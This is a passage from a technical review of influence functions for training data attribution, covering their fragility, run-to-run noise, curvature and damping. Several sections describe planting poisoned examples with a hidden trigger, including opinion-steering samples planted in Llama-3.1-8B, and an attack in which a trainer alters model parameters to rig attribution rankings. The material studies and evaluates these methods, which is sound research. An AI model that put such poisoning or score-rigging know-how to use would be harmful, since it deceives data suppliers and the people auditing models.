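*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) replies that the apparent fragility may come from the validation procedure. Epifano and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random initialisations and found no statistically significant effect of network width or depth on the rank correlation. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

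This is a fair criticism of the Iris result, but the new experiment was not an exact repeat. Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer's parameters and retrained only that layer after removing an example. This reduces the problem to a form of logistic regression, where influence functions work well, so it is not surprising that depth made little difference. Basu and colleagues describe no such restriction in their Iris experiment.

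Epifano and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to retraining from the optimum. The influence formula assumes that the parameters stay near the minimum where training ended. When they plotted the test loss during retraining, it settled smoothly for the Iris network but jumped sharply for a small MNIST network. They take the jump as a sign that the MNIST network had left its minimum. If so, part of the measured change comes from moving to another minimum, not from removing the example.

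The argument is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. The MNIST network with the jumps had a single layer of 128 units, and elsewhere in the paper the same kind of network has a rank correlation of about 0.85. The jumps evidently did not prevent good agreement there, so the plot doesn't explain the poor agreement in larger networks.

They also criticise rank correlation as a measure because it can be high even when the estimates have large errors in size. In their example, the Iris and MNIST networks both have a rank correlation of about 0.85, but the estimated changes in loss match the true ones in size (up to a common scale) only for Iris. This flaw can't explain Basu and colleagues' low correlations, since in this example it makes the estimates look better than they are.

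The two groups largely agree about larger networks. Epifano and colleagues also saw the correlation fall sharply for LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they say they could not determine exactly where or why the procedure fails. In their reply, they give reasons to distrust the ground truth but do not show that the influence scores were accurate.

### Variation between training runs

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, had already asked whether the scores, and the effects they are supposed to predict, stay the same when a developer retrains the model. They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish two digits from MNIST or two letters from a similar dataset, CoMNIST. They varied, one at a time, the random initialisation, the order of the training data or the batch size (the number of examples per training step), and compared the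 scores from pairs of models.

The table shows the average rank correlations for MNIST. Representer point selection scores each training example by how similar its features in the last hidden layer are to those of the test example, weighted by how strongly the training loss responds to the training example. Gradient cosine is the gradient dot product after scaling both gradients to length 1.

| Method | Different initialisation | Different data order | Different batch size |
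|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Representer point selection | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In the table, influence functions and leave-one-out retraining give almost unrelated rankings from run to run. A new initialisation therefore reorders influence scores about as much as the attack on flower images did. The other methods are fairly repeatable, although K and Søgaard call all the methods extremely sensitive.

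The top of the ranking was slightly more repeatable. Between initialisations, the top tenth of examples by influence score overlapped by 26%, and the top tenth by leave-one-out effect overlapped by 19%. Random selections would overlap by 10%. Much of the change in ranking therefore probably involves examples with effects close to zero.

The instability of leave-one-out retraining is a bigger problem, because Basu and colleagues and many others used this retraining as the standard of accuracy. Suppose that removing an example raises a test loss by 0.01 on average, but the measured change varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the noise is roughly normal, a single measurement has the wrong sign 42% of the time. The average of 100 measurements still has a standard error of 0.005, half the size of the effect.

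K and Søgaard propose averaging scores over many models. They averaged over 20 models, did the same with 20 others, and compared the two averages. For TracIn on MNIST, the rank correlation rose from 0.75 for single models to 0.94. For leave-one-out retraining it rose only from 0.05 to 0.13, although the ordinary correlation, which gives large effects more weight, rose from 0.24 to 0.60. For influence functions the rank correlation stayed at about zero, so averaging over 20 models was evidently not enough. K and Søgaard also found that small changes in damping changed influence function scores a lot.

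### Planted poison as a test

K and Søgaard no longer trusted leave-one-out retraining as a standard, so they proposed a test with a known answer. They added a small trigger pattern to 100 training images of the digit 0 and changed their labels to 1. A model trained on this data learns to associate the trigger with the label 1. If it then classifies a new 0 that contains the trigger as a 1, the poisoned training images must be the cause, and a good attribution method should give them higher scores than the clean images.

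When scores were averaged over 20 models and 100 test images with the trigger, every method gave the poisoned images the highest scores on MNIST, but only gradient cosine and two versions of TracIn did so on CoMNIST. Representer point selection failed there even though it was among the most repeatable methods, so a method can produce stable rankings and still miss the actual cause.

The test avoids the noise of removing one example, but it is easier to pass. The hundred poisoned images share a conspicuous pattern, so a method could find them by similarity alone. The test also compares average scores for whole groups, so it doesn't show whether a method ranks individual examples correctly. Removing one poisoned image might barely change the prediction, since the model can still learn the same rule from the other 99.

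In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to test a new method designed to account for randomness in training. They report that the method reliably detects training samples planted to steer the model's opinions.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, replaced the artificial trigger with ordinary properties of text, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that have the property, to confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property. Ranking such examples highly isn't necessarily an error, since a model can also learn a construction from related ones.

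### What later work confirmed and revised

Several groups have confirmed that training randomness can hide the effect of a single example. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) tested whether leave-one-out effects differed from zero by more than the noise between runs. It reports average p-values, and a high value means that noise dominates. For a two-layer network on a small MNIST subset, the average was 0.331 when the initialisation varied and 0.025 when only the composition of the training batches varied. With only the batches varying, the average was 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger image model.

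If there were no real effects, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of about 0.5, so 0.786 suggests that this test may overstate the noise. The figures are more useful for comparing conditions than as exact measurements. Nguyen and colleagues also found some pairs of training and test examples with consistent effects in most experiments, and they recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. They warn that gradient cosine looked much more stable than the real effects, which they interpret as overconfidence. Such overconfidence may also partly explain the high correlations in K and Søgaard's table.

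The instability also appears in newer methods and outside image classification. Panda and colleagues changed only the order of the training data, and influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all selected different examples. In one comparison they swapped two MNIST images, and one image scored much higher when it came first. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports similar instability in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Across three runs with identical settings, the direction of gradients separated the relevant attempts better than chance in two runs, and the size of gradients did so in a different pair of runs.

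Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how far such noise lowers measured accuracy. They studied the linear datamodeling score, which relies on retraining on random subsets of the data. Let λ be the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance of the real differences between subsets. If researchers average R retrained models per subset, then

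measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly when both quantities are roughly normally distributed. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, λ was 3.43, so even a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one retrained model per subset, and 0.77 with the usual five. For two language tasks, λ was 0.19 and 0.39, so a perfect method would score 0.92 and 0.85 with a single retrained model. These figures are for whole subsets. Removing one example usually has a much smaller effect, so the noise matters far more in tests like those of Basu and colleagues.

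With enough averaging, the effect of a single example becomes measurable. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports correlations approaching 0.9 for a small network after averaging over hundreds of seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices), though its method takes more compute than influence functions. *LoRIF* (2026) used a language model with 124 million parameters and a training set of 1,024 text sequences. Its leave-one-out check removed 50 randomly chosen sequences one at a time and averaged the results over 50 seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. The average rank correlation was 0.36 for LoGra and 0.40 for LoRIF, a variant of LoGra that needs less storage. Some noise remains even after 50 seeds, so the true agreement could be higher.

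Bae and colleagues also revised the conclusion, by changing what they compared influence scores with. For each of five networks trained on MNIST, they first removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and retrained from scratch. The rank correlations between influence scores and the effects of retraining were all between −0.08 and 0.12. When they instead reduced one example's weight and used penalties to keep the network close to its current parameters and predictions, the correlations with the same scores were between 0.52 and 0.99. They conclude that influence functions are not necessarily fragile, but estimate a different quantity from the one users usually have in mind. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship between depth and the sources of disagreement, though they agree that weight decay helps.

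This defence is useful for researchers who want to improve the estimates. But suppose a contract pays authors according to what would happen if the company trained its model without their books. The payments can still be wrong even if the estimates closely match the new target.

### Error, variation and manipulation

An influence score is inaccurate if it differs from the effect it is supposed to predict, so anyone judging its accuracy has to specify that effect. The same score can closely predict the effect of a small, constrained change to the current model but be useless for predicting the result of training from scratch.

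An explanation method can be accurate and still rank the training examples differently between runs, because two honestly trained models can rely on different examples.

Manipulation means someone chose a change because of its effect on the scores. Evidence of an attack that involves retraining has to include a comparison with ordinary runs. If a supplier's score falls after a company retrains its model, the fall suggests manipulation only if it is larger than new seeds usually cause, or if it recurs across many seeds.

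Even this comparison can miss a company that trains ten models honestly and releases the one that gives a supplier the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed across runs, the released model's score will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean on average, even though nothing about its training was unusual.

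## How curvature and damping shape the scores

The influence formula divides by curvature, so small changes to a gradient matter most in directions where the training loss is nearly flat. Damping suppresses those directions, which makes the scores steadier but also changes the ranking and what the scores measure.

### The score as a sum over directions

The Hessian H is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of length 1. Each eigenvector is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue λₖ is the curvature of the training loss in that direction. The influence formula splits into one term per direction:

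−gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ = −Σₖ (gₜ·vₖ)(gᵢ·vₖ) / λₖ.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 1 in a steep direction and 0.01 in a flat one, so H = diag(1, 0.01). The test gradient is (1, 0.05), which lies almost entirely in the steep direction. Training example a has the gradient (1, 0) and training example b has (0, 1). Without the formula's overall minus sign, so that a positive score means a helpful example, the scores are

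a: 1 × 1 / 1 = 1

b: 0.05 × 1 / 0.01 = 5.

Example b ranks first, although the test gradient has only a small component along b's gradient. Suppose someone alters the test input so that the second component of its gradient goes from 0.05 to −0.05. This turns the gradient by less than six degrees. The score of a stays at 1, but the score of b falls from 5 to −5, so the most helpful example becomes a harmful one.

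Most training examples are less extreme than b. If a classifier's probabilities match the data, H equals the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training set, as it does exactly in the earlier spam filter example. The average squared component of a training gradient along vₖ is then λₖ, so a typical component is about √λₖ. At most 1% of training examples can have a component as large as b's.

If an attacker moves gₜ by an amount c along vₖ, the typical change in a score is therefore

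c √λₖ / λₖ = c / √λₖ.

In the example, this is ten times larger in the flat direction than in the steep one. The directions an attacker can exploit are the nearly flat ones. A direction with exactly zero curvature is harmless, because no training gradient has a component along it, so it adds nothing to the score.

### How damping changes the ranking

Damping adds a constant γ to the diagonal of H. The eigenvectors stay the same and each eigenvalue rises to λₖ + γ, so each term in the sum shrinks to λₖ/(λₖ + γ) of its undamped size. With γ = 0.1, the term for the steep direction in the example shrinks to 91% of its undamped size, and the term for the flat direction shrinks to 9%.

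| Damping γ | Score of a | Score of b, original input | Score of b, altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | −5.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.50 | −2.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The order reverses at a damping of about 0.042. Above that value, a ranks first both before and after the alteration. However, if the right score for b was 5, the estimate at γ = 0.1 is too small by a factor of 11. With very heavy damping, the ranking approaches that of the gradient dot product.

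Damping also makes the directions with curvature close to the damping constant γ the most exposed, because the typical change in a score becomes c √λₖ/(λₖ + γ), which is largest at λₖ = γ. The largest typical change is c/(2√γ), so reducing it tenfold requires raising the damping a hundredfold.

The choice of damping can matter financially even without tampering. In the spam filter, the curvature was 2/99 for the rare word and 20/99 for the common one. A damping of 0.1 reduces a rare-word email's score to 17% of its undamped value and a common-word email's score to 67%, so the rare-word email's advantage shrinks from tenfold to 2.5-fold. If scores determined payments, suppliers of unusual material would want light damping and suppliers of ordinary material heavy damping.

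Weight decay has a related effect, because it adds a constant to the curvature of the loss that training minimises. This may partly explain why Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates on Iris agreed much better with retraining when they used weight decay. Unlike damping, which changes only the estimate, weight decay also changes the trained model.

Damping can also create the small divisors it is meant to remove. If training stops before a minimum, the loss may curve downwards in some directions, which gives H negative eigenvalues. Adding a damping of 0.1 to an eigenvalue of −0.09 gives a divisor of only 0.01.

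### Approximating the inverse in practice

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is usually too large to invert directly. Software either approximates the result of the inversion step by step or replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to invert.

The step-by-step method uses the matrix version of the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, known as the Neumann series. It approximates the damped inverse times the test gradient by

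α Σⱼ (Id − α(H + γ Id))ʲ gₜ, for j = 0, …, J − 1.

Here Id is the identity matrix, J is the number of terms, and α is a step size smaller than 1 divided by the largest damped eigenvalue. Each new term requires only multiplying H by a vector, which software can do without constructing the full matrix H. LiSSA, the version that Koh and Liang used, estimates these products from small random batches of data and averages several trials.

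The series converges quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. In the two-parameter example with no damping and α = 0.9, the score for *a* reaches its correct value of 1.00 after ten terms, but the score for *b* reaches only 0.43. The score for *b* overtakes that for *a* at 25 terms and takes 255 terms to reach 90% of its correct value. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after J terms has roughly the same effect as adding damping of 1/(αJ). This is 0.11 for ten terms in the example, so a calculation can be heavily damped even when no damping is declared.

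Structured approximations simplify the matrix in several stages. The first stage replaces H with the Gauss-Newton matrix

G = (1/n) Σⱼ Fⱼᵀ Cⱼ Fⱼ,

where Fⱼ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example j with respect to the parameters, and Cⱼ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. G leaves out the curvature of the network itself, meaning the second derivatives of its outputs. The omitted part is small if the model fits its training data almost perfectly, or if its outputs change almost linearly with the parameters, as in very wide networks. For logistic regression it is zero. With the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

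The next stage drops the entries of G that link parameters in different layers. This leaves one block per layer, and software can invert each block separately.

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, then simplifies each block. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs u and the error signals s that back-propagation computes at its outputs. The exact block averages the products of uuᵀ and ssᵀ over the data, while K-FAC averages each separately and multiplies the two averages, as if inputs and error signals were independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block has a trillion entries and the two averages together have two million.

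K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs and error signals are independent, which can be a poor assumption. For example, if a layer has a single weight, its input is 1 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest, and its error signal is 1 when the input is 0 and 0 otherwise, then the weight's gradient is always zero. Its true curvature is therefore zero, but K-FAC multiplies the mean squared input by the mean squared error signal and gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

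EK-FAC corrects part of this error. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but recalculates the curvature along each one by averaging the squared gradient component in that direction. In the one-weight layer, this gives the correct value of zero. In larger layers, the eigenvectors can also be wrong, and EK-FAC does not correct them.

### Which approximations cost the most accuracy

A more accurate estimate of curvature does not necessarily give more accurate scores, because the influence formula makes other assumptions that neural networks violate. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, so that they could compute the exact Hessian. To measure accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they retrained 5,000 models per setting, using 50 random seeds for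 each of 100 random halves of the data.

Closer approximations to the Hessian gave more accurate scores. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the separate layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table shows, for a network with eight layers, how much each step of approximation contributed to the total error in the inverse and to the total drop in LDS.

| Step | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
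|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | under 1% | 5% |
| Dropping links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% (a small gain) | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The size of an error poorly predicts how much accuracy is lost. After 10 epochs, the switch to Gauss-Newton caused only 4% of the error but 72% of the lost accuracy, because the network was far from fitting its data and its own curvature still mattered. After 1,000 epochs, the switch did almost no harm, and dropping the links between layers did the most.

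K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues account for most of the error in most settings. The abstract also attributes most of the lost accuracy to them, but the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for less than half of the LDS loss in every reported setting.

Hong and colleagues also left out the flattest directions, which are the most difficult. They used no damping but discarded every eigenvalue smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude, and tried no other threshold. Their results show that getting the remaining curvature right helps, but not how much the flattest directions matter.

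The benefit of the eigenvalue correction is less clear at the scale of language models, where Sindlinger and colleagues found that EK-FAC did not clearly improve on K-FAC. They also compared K-FAC with plain gradient similarity, which uses no curvature, and with TrackStar, which rescales compressed gradients by their covariance. K-FAC was best at finding the training sentences behind four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was best for facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The study used only one training run per model, and finding relevant sentences is easier than predicting the effect of retraining.

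### Accuracy depends on nearly flat directions

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combined the two ways of approximating the inverse in a method called ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves it step by step. Each step measures how far the current answer x is from satisfying (G + γ Id)x = gₜ, divides the difference by EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature in each direction, and adds a fraction of the result to x. Dividing by the curvature lets x move much further in flat directions than it would in the ordinary series.

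In the two-parameter example, suppose EK-FAC estimates the flat curvature as 0.02 instead of 0.01. The score of b then starts at 2.5 instead of 5. With a step size of 1, each step halves the remaining error, so the score goes to 3.75, 4.38 and 4.69. After three steps, the score is closer to 5 than it is after 255 terms of the ordinary series.

In experiments, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. Its influence scores reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. The improvement over EK-FAC was largest for ResNet-9, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, where ASTRA's averaged scores reached 0.6 and EK-FAC's reached 0.25. EK-FAC makes additional simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers.

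They then asked which directions the improvement came from. On MNIST and FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), they sorted directions by EK-FAC's eigenvalues. They recalculated the scores using only directions with curvature above 0.1, then above 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001. The scores were much less accurate when restricted to directions of high curvature. During the ordinary series, these directions settled first, and the LDS kept rising as those of lower curvature settled. They conclude that directions of low curvature are essential to good estimates.

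Removing the effect of nearly flat directions would protect the ranking from small changes in gradients, but it would also make the scores less accurate by removing information they depend on. These directions may also contribute to the differences between honest training runs, since the loss does little to pull the parameters to the same place along them. Some methods discard these directions by projecting gradients into a smaller space, but only to save memory.

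The conflict between accuracy and stability is only partial, because too little damping also makes scores inaccurate. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of several methods across a wide range of settings. For influence functions computed with conjugate gradients, another step-by-step solver, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. As damping increased, accuracy often rose to a single peak and then declined. More damping should therefore improve both accuracy and stability up to the peak, and reduce accuracy in exchange for stability only beyond it.

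The peak is consistent with the ASTRA result if moderately flat directions carry useful information and the flattest ones carry mostly error. The ASTRA experiment on flat directions used a damping of 0.0001, which reduces the term for a direction with a curvature of 0.00001 to 9% of its undamped size, so the experiment provides little evidence about flatter directions.

The damping value that gives the most accurate scores is hard to find, because it depends on the dataset and the model, and measuring accuracy requires retraining the model many times. Wang, Deng and colleagues derived a way to choose the damping without retraining and found that it worked well in several standard tests. They also explained why TRAK's accuracy sometimes fell when researchers kept more dimensions of the gradients. More dimensions bring the covariance matrix closer to being singular, so it needs more damping.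 With the damping adjusted, keeping more dimensions improved accuracy.

Two damping values can give a similar LDS but different rankings. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied the damping from 0.005 to 0.1 for a small network and found that the accuracy of standard influence scores varied only somewhat more than that of its own method. But if two sets of predictions each have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Whoever computes the scores could therefore try several defensible damping values and report the ranking they prefer.

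These experiments show what makes the scores accurate, and the formula shows where small changes have the largest effect. But none of the experiments attacked the scores, so they did not measure how much protection a given amount of damping provides.

### What a damped score measures

Adding γ to the diagonal of H is equivalent to adding the penalty (γ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss. The penalty has no slope at θ₀, so the current parameters remain the minimum, but it adds γ to the curvature in every direction. A damped score therefore estimates the effect of removing an example when the parameters have to stay close to their current values.

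Bae and colleagues separated this change from the other reasons why influence scores and leave-one-out retraining disagree. They found five.

| Component | Retraining from scratch | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Starts from the initial random parameters | Starts from the current parameters |
| Proximity gap | Lets the parameters move freely | Penalises movement, because of damping |
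| Non-convergence gap | Also changes the model by training it further | Treats the current model as finished |
| Linearization error | Includes the full, curved response | Extends a straight line from the current parameters |
| Solver error | Needs no inverse | Computes the inverse only approximately |

The first three are "gaps" between two different questions, and only the last two are errors in the calculation.

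The non-convergence gap arises because further training changes an unfinished model even if nobody removes an example, as Basu and colleagues saw on ImageNet. To exclude that change, Bae and colleagues replaced the training loss with a measure of how much the predictions have changed. Write θₛ for the parameters at which training stopped. For each training example j, let Dⱼ(θ) be the loss at the new outputs minus the straight-line extension of the loss from the old outputs. With the usual losses, Dⱼ is zero when the outputs stay the same and never negative. The new problem is to find the parameters that minimise

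(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ) + (γ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where ε = −1/n corresponds to removing example i. The solution, as a function of ε, is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It represents a model that unlearns one example while keeping its other predictions, and its parameters, close to what they were. For squared error and cross-entropy, the first term amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the original labels.

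The PBRF also explains why the Gauss-Newton matrix works for models that have not finished training. At θₛ, each Dⱼ has zero slope with respect to the outputs. The part of the curvature that Gauss-Newton omits is multiplied by that slope, so it vanishes, and the curvature of the whole expression at ε = 0 is exactly G + γ Id. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped Gauss-Newton score as the exact influence for the PBRF. The score is exact only for a very small change in an example's weight, because removing the example completely still introduces linearization error. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses the same damped matrix and treats the PBRF as its target.

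Bae and colleagues measured the five components on tabular data, images and text by comparing the networks' outputs at each stage. For regularised logistic regression, all five were small. For most of the neural networks, the two errors were at least ten times smaller than the three gaps. In a small language model trained for only ten epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

Influence scores still did not closely match the results of retraining when the retraining started from the current parameters. On MNIST, the rank correlations between the two ranged from −0.51 to 0.58 across five networks, though each value is rough because it rests on only 20 removed examples. The researchers also found that more damping reduced the solver and linearization errors but widened the proximity gap, a trade-off that the penalty implies.

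In the two-parameter example, b's two scores can both be correct because they measure the effects of different amounts of training. If the training loss is exactly quadratic, the ten-term series gives the effect of changing an example's weight and then taking ten steps of gradient descent from the current parameters. So b's score is 0.43 for ten further steps and 5 for training until the parameters settle. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) finds that the amount of training also matters in real networks. The sensitivity of the parameters to an example's weight can grow with the number of training steps until the first-order approximation fails, so influence scores are predictive for only a limited number of fine-tuning steps.

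Damping makes the ranking steadier, but the explanation in terms of full retraining remains as unstable as before. In the quadratic example, when the altered test input moves b's undamped score from 5 to −5, the effect of full retraining also reverses. A damping of 0.1 keeps a in first place only because the damped score measures the effect of a much smaller change to the model.

### Predicting a distribution of models

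Both retraining and the PBRF compare single models, although repeated training produces a different model each time. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* instead studies how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training might produce. Removal can change the average prediction, how much predictions vary between runs, or the overall shape of the distribution.

The training examples that most affect a prediction's average can differ from those that most affect how much it varies between runs. On MNIST, researchers used influence functions to find training images whose removal would make a prediction vary less between runs while hardly changing its average, and retraining confirmed the effect. A ranking by average effect, which the LDS evaluates, would miss such images.

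The distributional view also gives a justification for influence functions that doesn't require a single best set of parameters. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. If r is the sensitivity of the parameters to lowering that weight, and η is the learning rate, an average training step changes it to

(Id − ηH) r + η gᵢ.

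Near a minimum, repeating this step produces the same series that LiSSA uses. The researchers prove that, if training converges to a local minimum and certain other conditions hold, r approaches the influence-function answer plus a part that lies only in exactly flat directions. In a regression task on concrete strength, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 0.9 late in training, and the exactly flat part was negligible.

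The proof requires each curvature to be either zero or clearly above zero, which excludes positive curvatures arbitrarily close to zero. In directions with such small positive curvature, r would take extremely long to settle, and a small change in a gradient has the largest effect. The theorem makes influence functions more credible for long, well-behaved training runs, but it doesn't show that they are stable.

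*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids inverting a Hessian. The method randomly samples many parameter settings near the trained model, favouring those with a low training loss, and records the losses on the training and test examples at each setting. The influence of a training example on a test example is the negative covariance of their losses, so the training example is helpful if the two losses tend to rise and fall together.

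This works because the spread of the samples depends on the curvature. In a quadratic bowl, their variance in each direction is proportional to 1/λₖ, so they spread out more in flat directions than in steep ones. In the two-parameter example, their variance would be 1 in the steep direction and 100 in the flat one, and the covariances would have the same sizes as before, 1 for a and 5 for b. For real networks, the covariance also includes effects that gradients and a single Hessian miss.

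On CIFAR-10, the method's LDS was higher than TRAK's and similar to EK-FAC's, slightly higher on small datasets and slightly lower on large ones. It did worse than EK-FAC on Pythia-14M, a small language model, and the researchers attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. In a speed test with only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for the largest models.

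The method also has a form of damping, a pull of strength γ that keeps the samples near the trained model. In a quadratic bowl, this pull reduces the spread from 1/λₖ to 1/(λₖ + γ). With γ = 0.1, the covariances for a and b would be 0.91 and 0.45, the same as the damped scores. A short sampling run has a similar effect to a short series, because samples that start at the trained model take a long time to spread out in flat directions. Kreer and colleagues found that the LDS was stable across a wide range of settings, but they acknowledge that γ partly defines what the method measures and that there is no rigorous account yet of how to choose it.

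## Training a different model with the same accuracy

A company that trains a model can manipulate the influence scores without changing the data or the calculation. Chhavi Yadav, Ruihan Wu and Kamalika Chaudhuri studied this attack in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*. In their setting, a data provider supplies the training data, a model trainer fits a model, and an influence calculator scores each training example by its total influence on a test set. The data and the test set are fixed, and the calculator is honest, but the trainer hands over a model with parameters θ′ instead of the honest parameters θ₀. The new model must have similar test accuracy, since the researchers assume that others check only accuracy.

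An attacker might manipulate influence scores for money or to make a model unfair. If a buyer pays for data according to influence rank, a trainer who colludes with a supplier can move that supplier's examples up the ranking, which is cheaper than collecting better data. Some developers also use influence scores to reweight training data so that the next model treats groups more equally, and an attacker can corrupt the scores to prevent this.

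### Moving one example to the top

Let V(z) be the credit of training example z, meaning its influence on all test examples added up, with the sign reversed so that helpful examples score high:

V(z) = −Σₜ I(z, zₜ).

(The paper's definition keeps the minus sign of I and still ranks from the highest score down, which would reward the most harmful examples. Its published algorithm omits the minus sign, which gives the order used here. The attack works in the same way for either order.)

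To promote a target example z*, the trainer looks for parameters θ′ that

minimise −V(z*) + (average of V(z) over all z in S), subject to dist(θ₀, θ′) ≤ C.

S is the set of training examples that currently rank above the target. The first term raises the target's credit, and the second lowers the credit of the examples in S. The limit C on the distance from the honest model stands in for the accuracy requirement, because a model close to θ₀ usually makes similar predictions. A larger C makes the attack succeed more often but reduces accuracy more. The researchers tried four values of C from 0.05 to 0.5. They started each attack from five random points within the allowed distance and took 100 steps, moving the parameters back within C whenever they went beyond it.

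The second term matters because a target's rank also depends on the credit other training examples get. Maximising only the target's own credit moved 44 to 64% of targets into the top ten, with at most three percentage points of accuracy lost. Also lowering the credit of every example ranked above the target raised this share to between 60 and 88%.

### Differentiating through an inverse Hessian

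Each step of the attack needs the gradient of the objective with respect to θ′. This gradient is hard to compute because the credit contains H⁻¹, and H changes with θ′. The largest model had about 206,000 parameters, so its full Hessian would have more than 40 billion entries. Iterative solvers avoid constructing it, but differentiating through all of their steps takes a lot of memory. The researchers could not compute even one gradient in the obvious way.

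They found a way around this. After a first step that replaces the objective with a weighted sum of influence scores, it has the form v₁ᵀH⁻¹v₂, where v₁ combines the test gradients and v₂ the training gradients. If u₁ = H⁻¹v₁ and u₂ = H⁻¹v₂, the chain rule gives its gradient as

(∇v₁)ᵀu₂ + u₁ᵀ(∇v₂) − u₁ᵀ(∇H)u₂.

With a single parameter, this is the quotient rule for v₁v₂/H. The software therefore computes u₁ and u₂ once per step, holds them fixed, and differentiates

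v₁ᵀu₂ + u₁ᵀv₂ − u₁ᵀHu₂.

This function has the same value and gradient as the original at the current parameters but contains no inverse to differentiate. A complete calculation of scores and gradients took about two minutes and, for the largest model, used 7 GB of memory.

### How often the targeted attack succeeded

The researchers tested the attack on CIFAR-10, Oxford-IIIT Pet (photographs in 37 classes) and Caltech-101 (photographs in 101 classes). They used a pre-trained network, ResNet-50, to convert each image to 2,048 features, and trained only a linear classifier on those features. For each dataset they chose 50 training images at random, excluding any already at the top, and attacked each separately.

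| Dataset | Training images | Honest accuracy | Reached rank one, at most 3 points lost | Reached rank one, best result | Accuracy lost for best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 6,941 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

The 64% for CIFAR-10 comes from only 50 targets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 76%. Even at 50%, a dishonest trainer could move half of all training images to first place out of 50,000.

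However, the attack is detectable. Losing three points of accuracy on Caltech-101 raises the error rate from 5.1% to 8.1%. The influence calculator already has the training data and could train its own copy to notice the gap, since a linear classifier of this kind takes little compute to train.

The researchers compared their attack with a simpler one that gives the target more weight in training. This baseline never moved a target to rank one. Within the three-point limit on lost accuracy, it moved at most 10% of targets into the top 300. Without that limit, it moved every target on Oxford-IIIT Pet into the top 300, but accuracy fell by 87 points.

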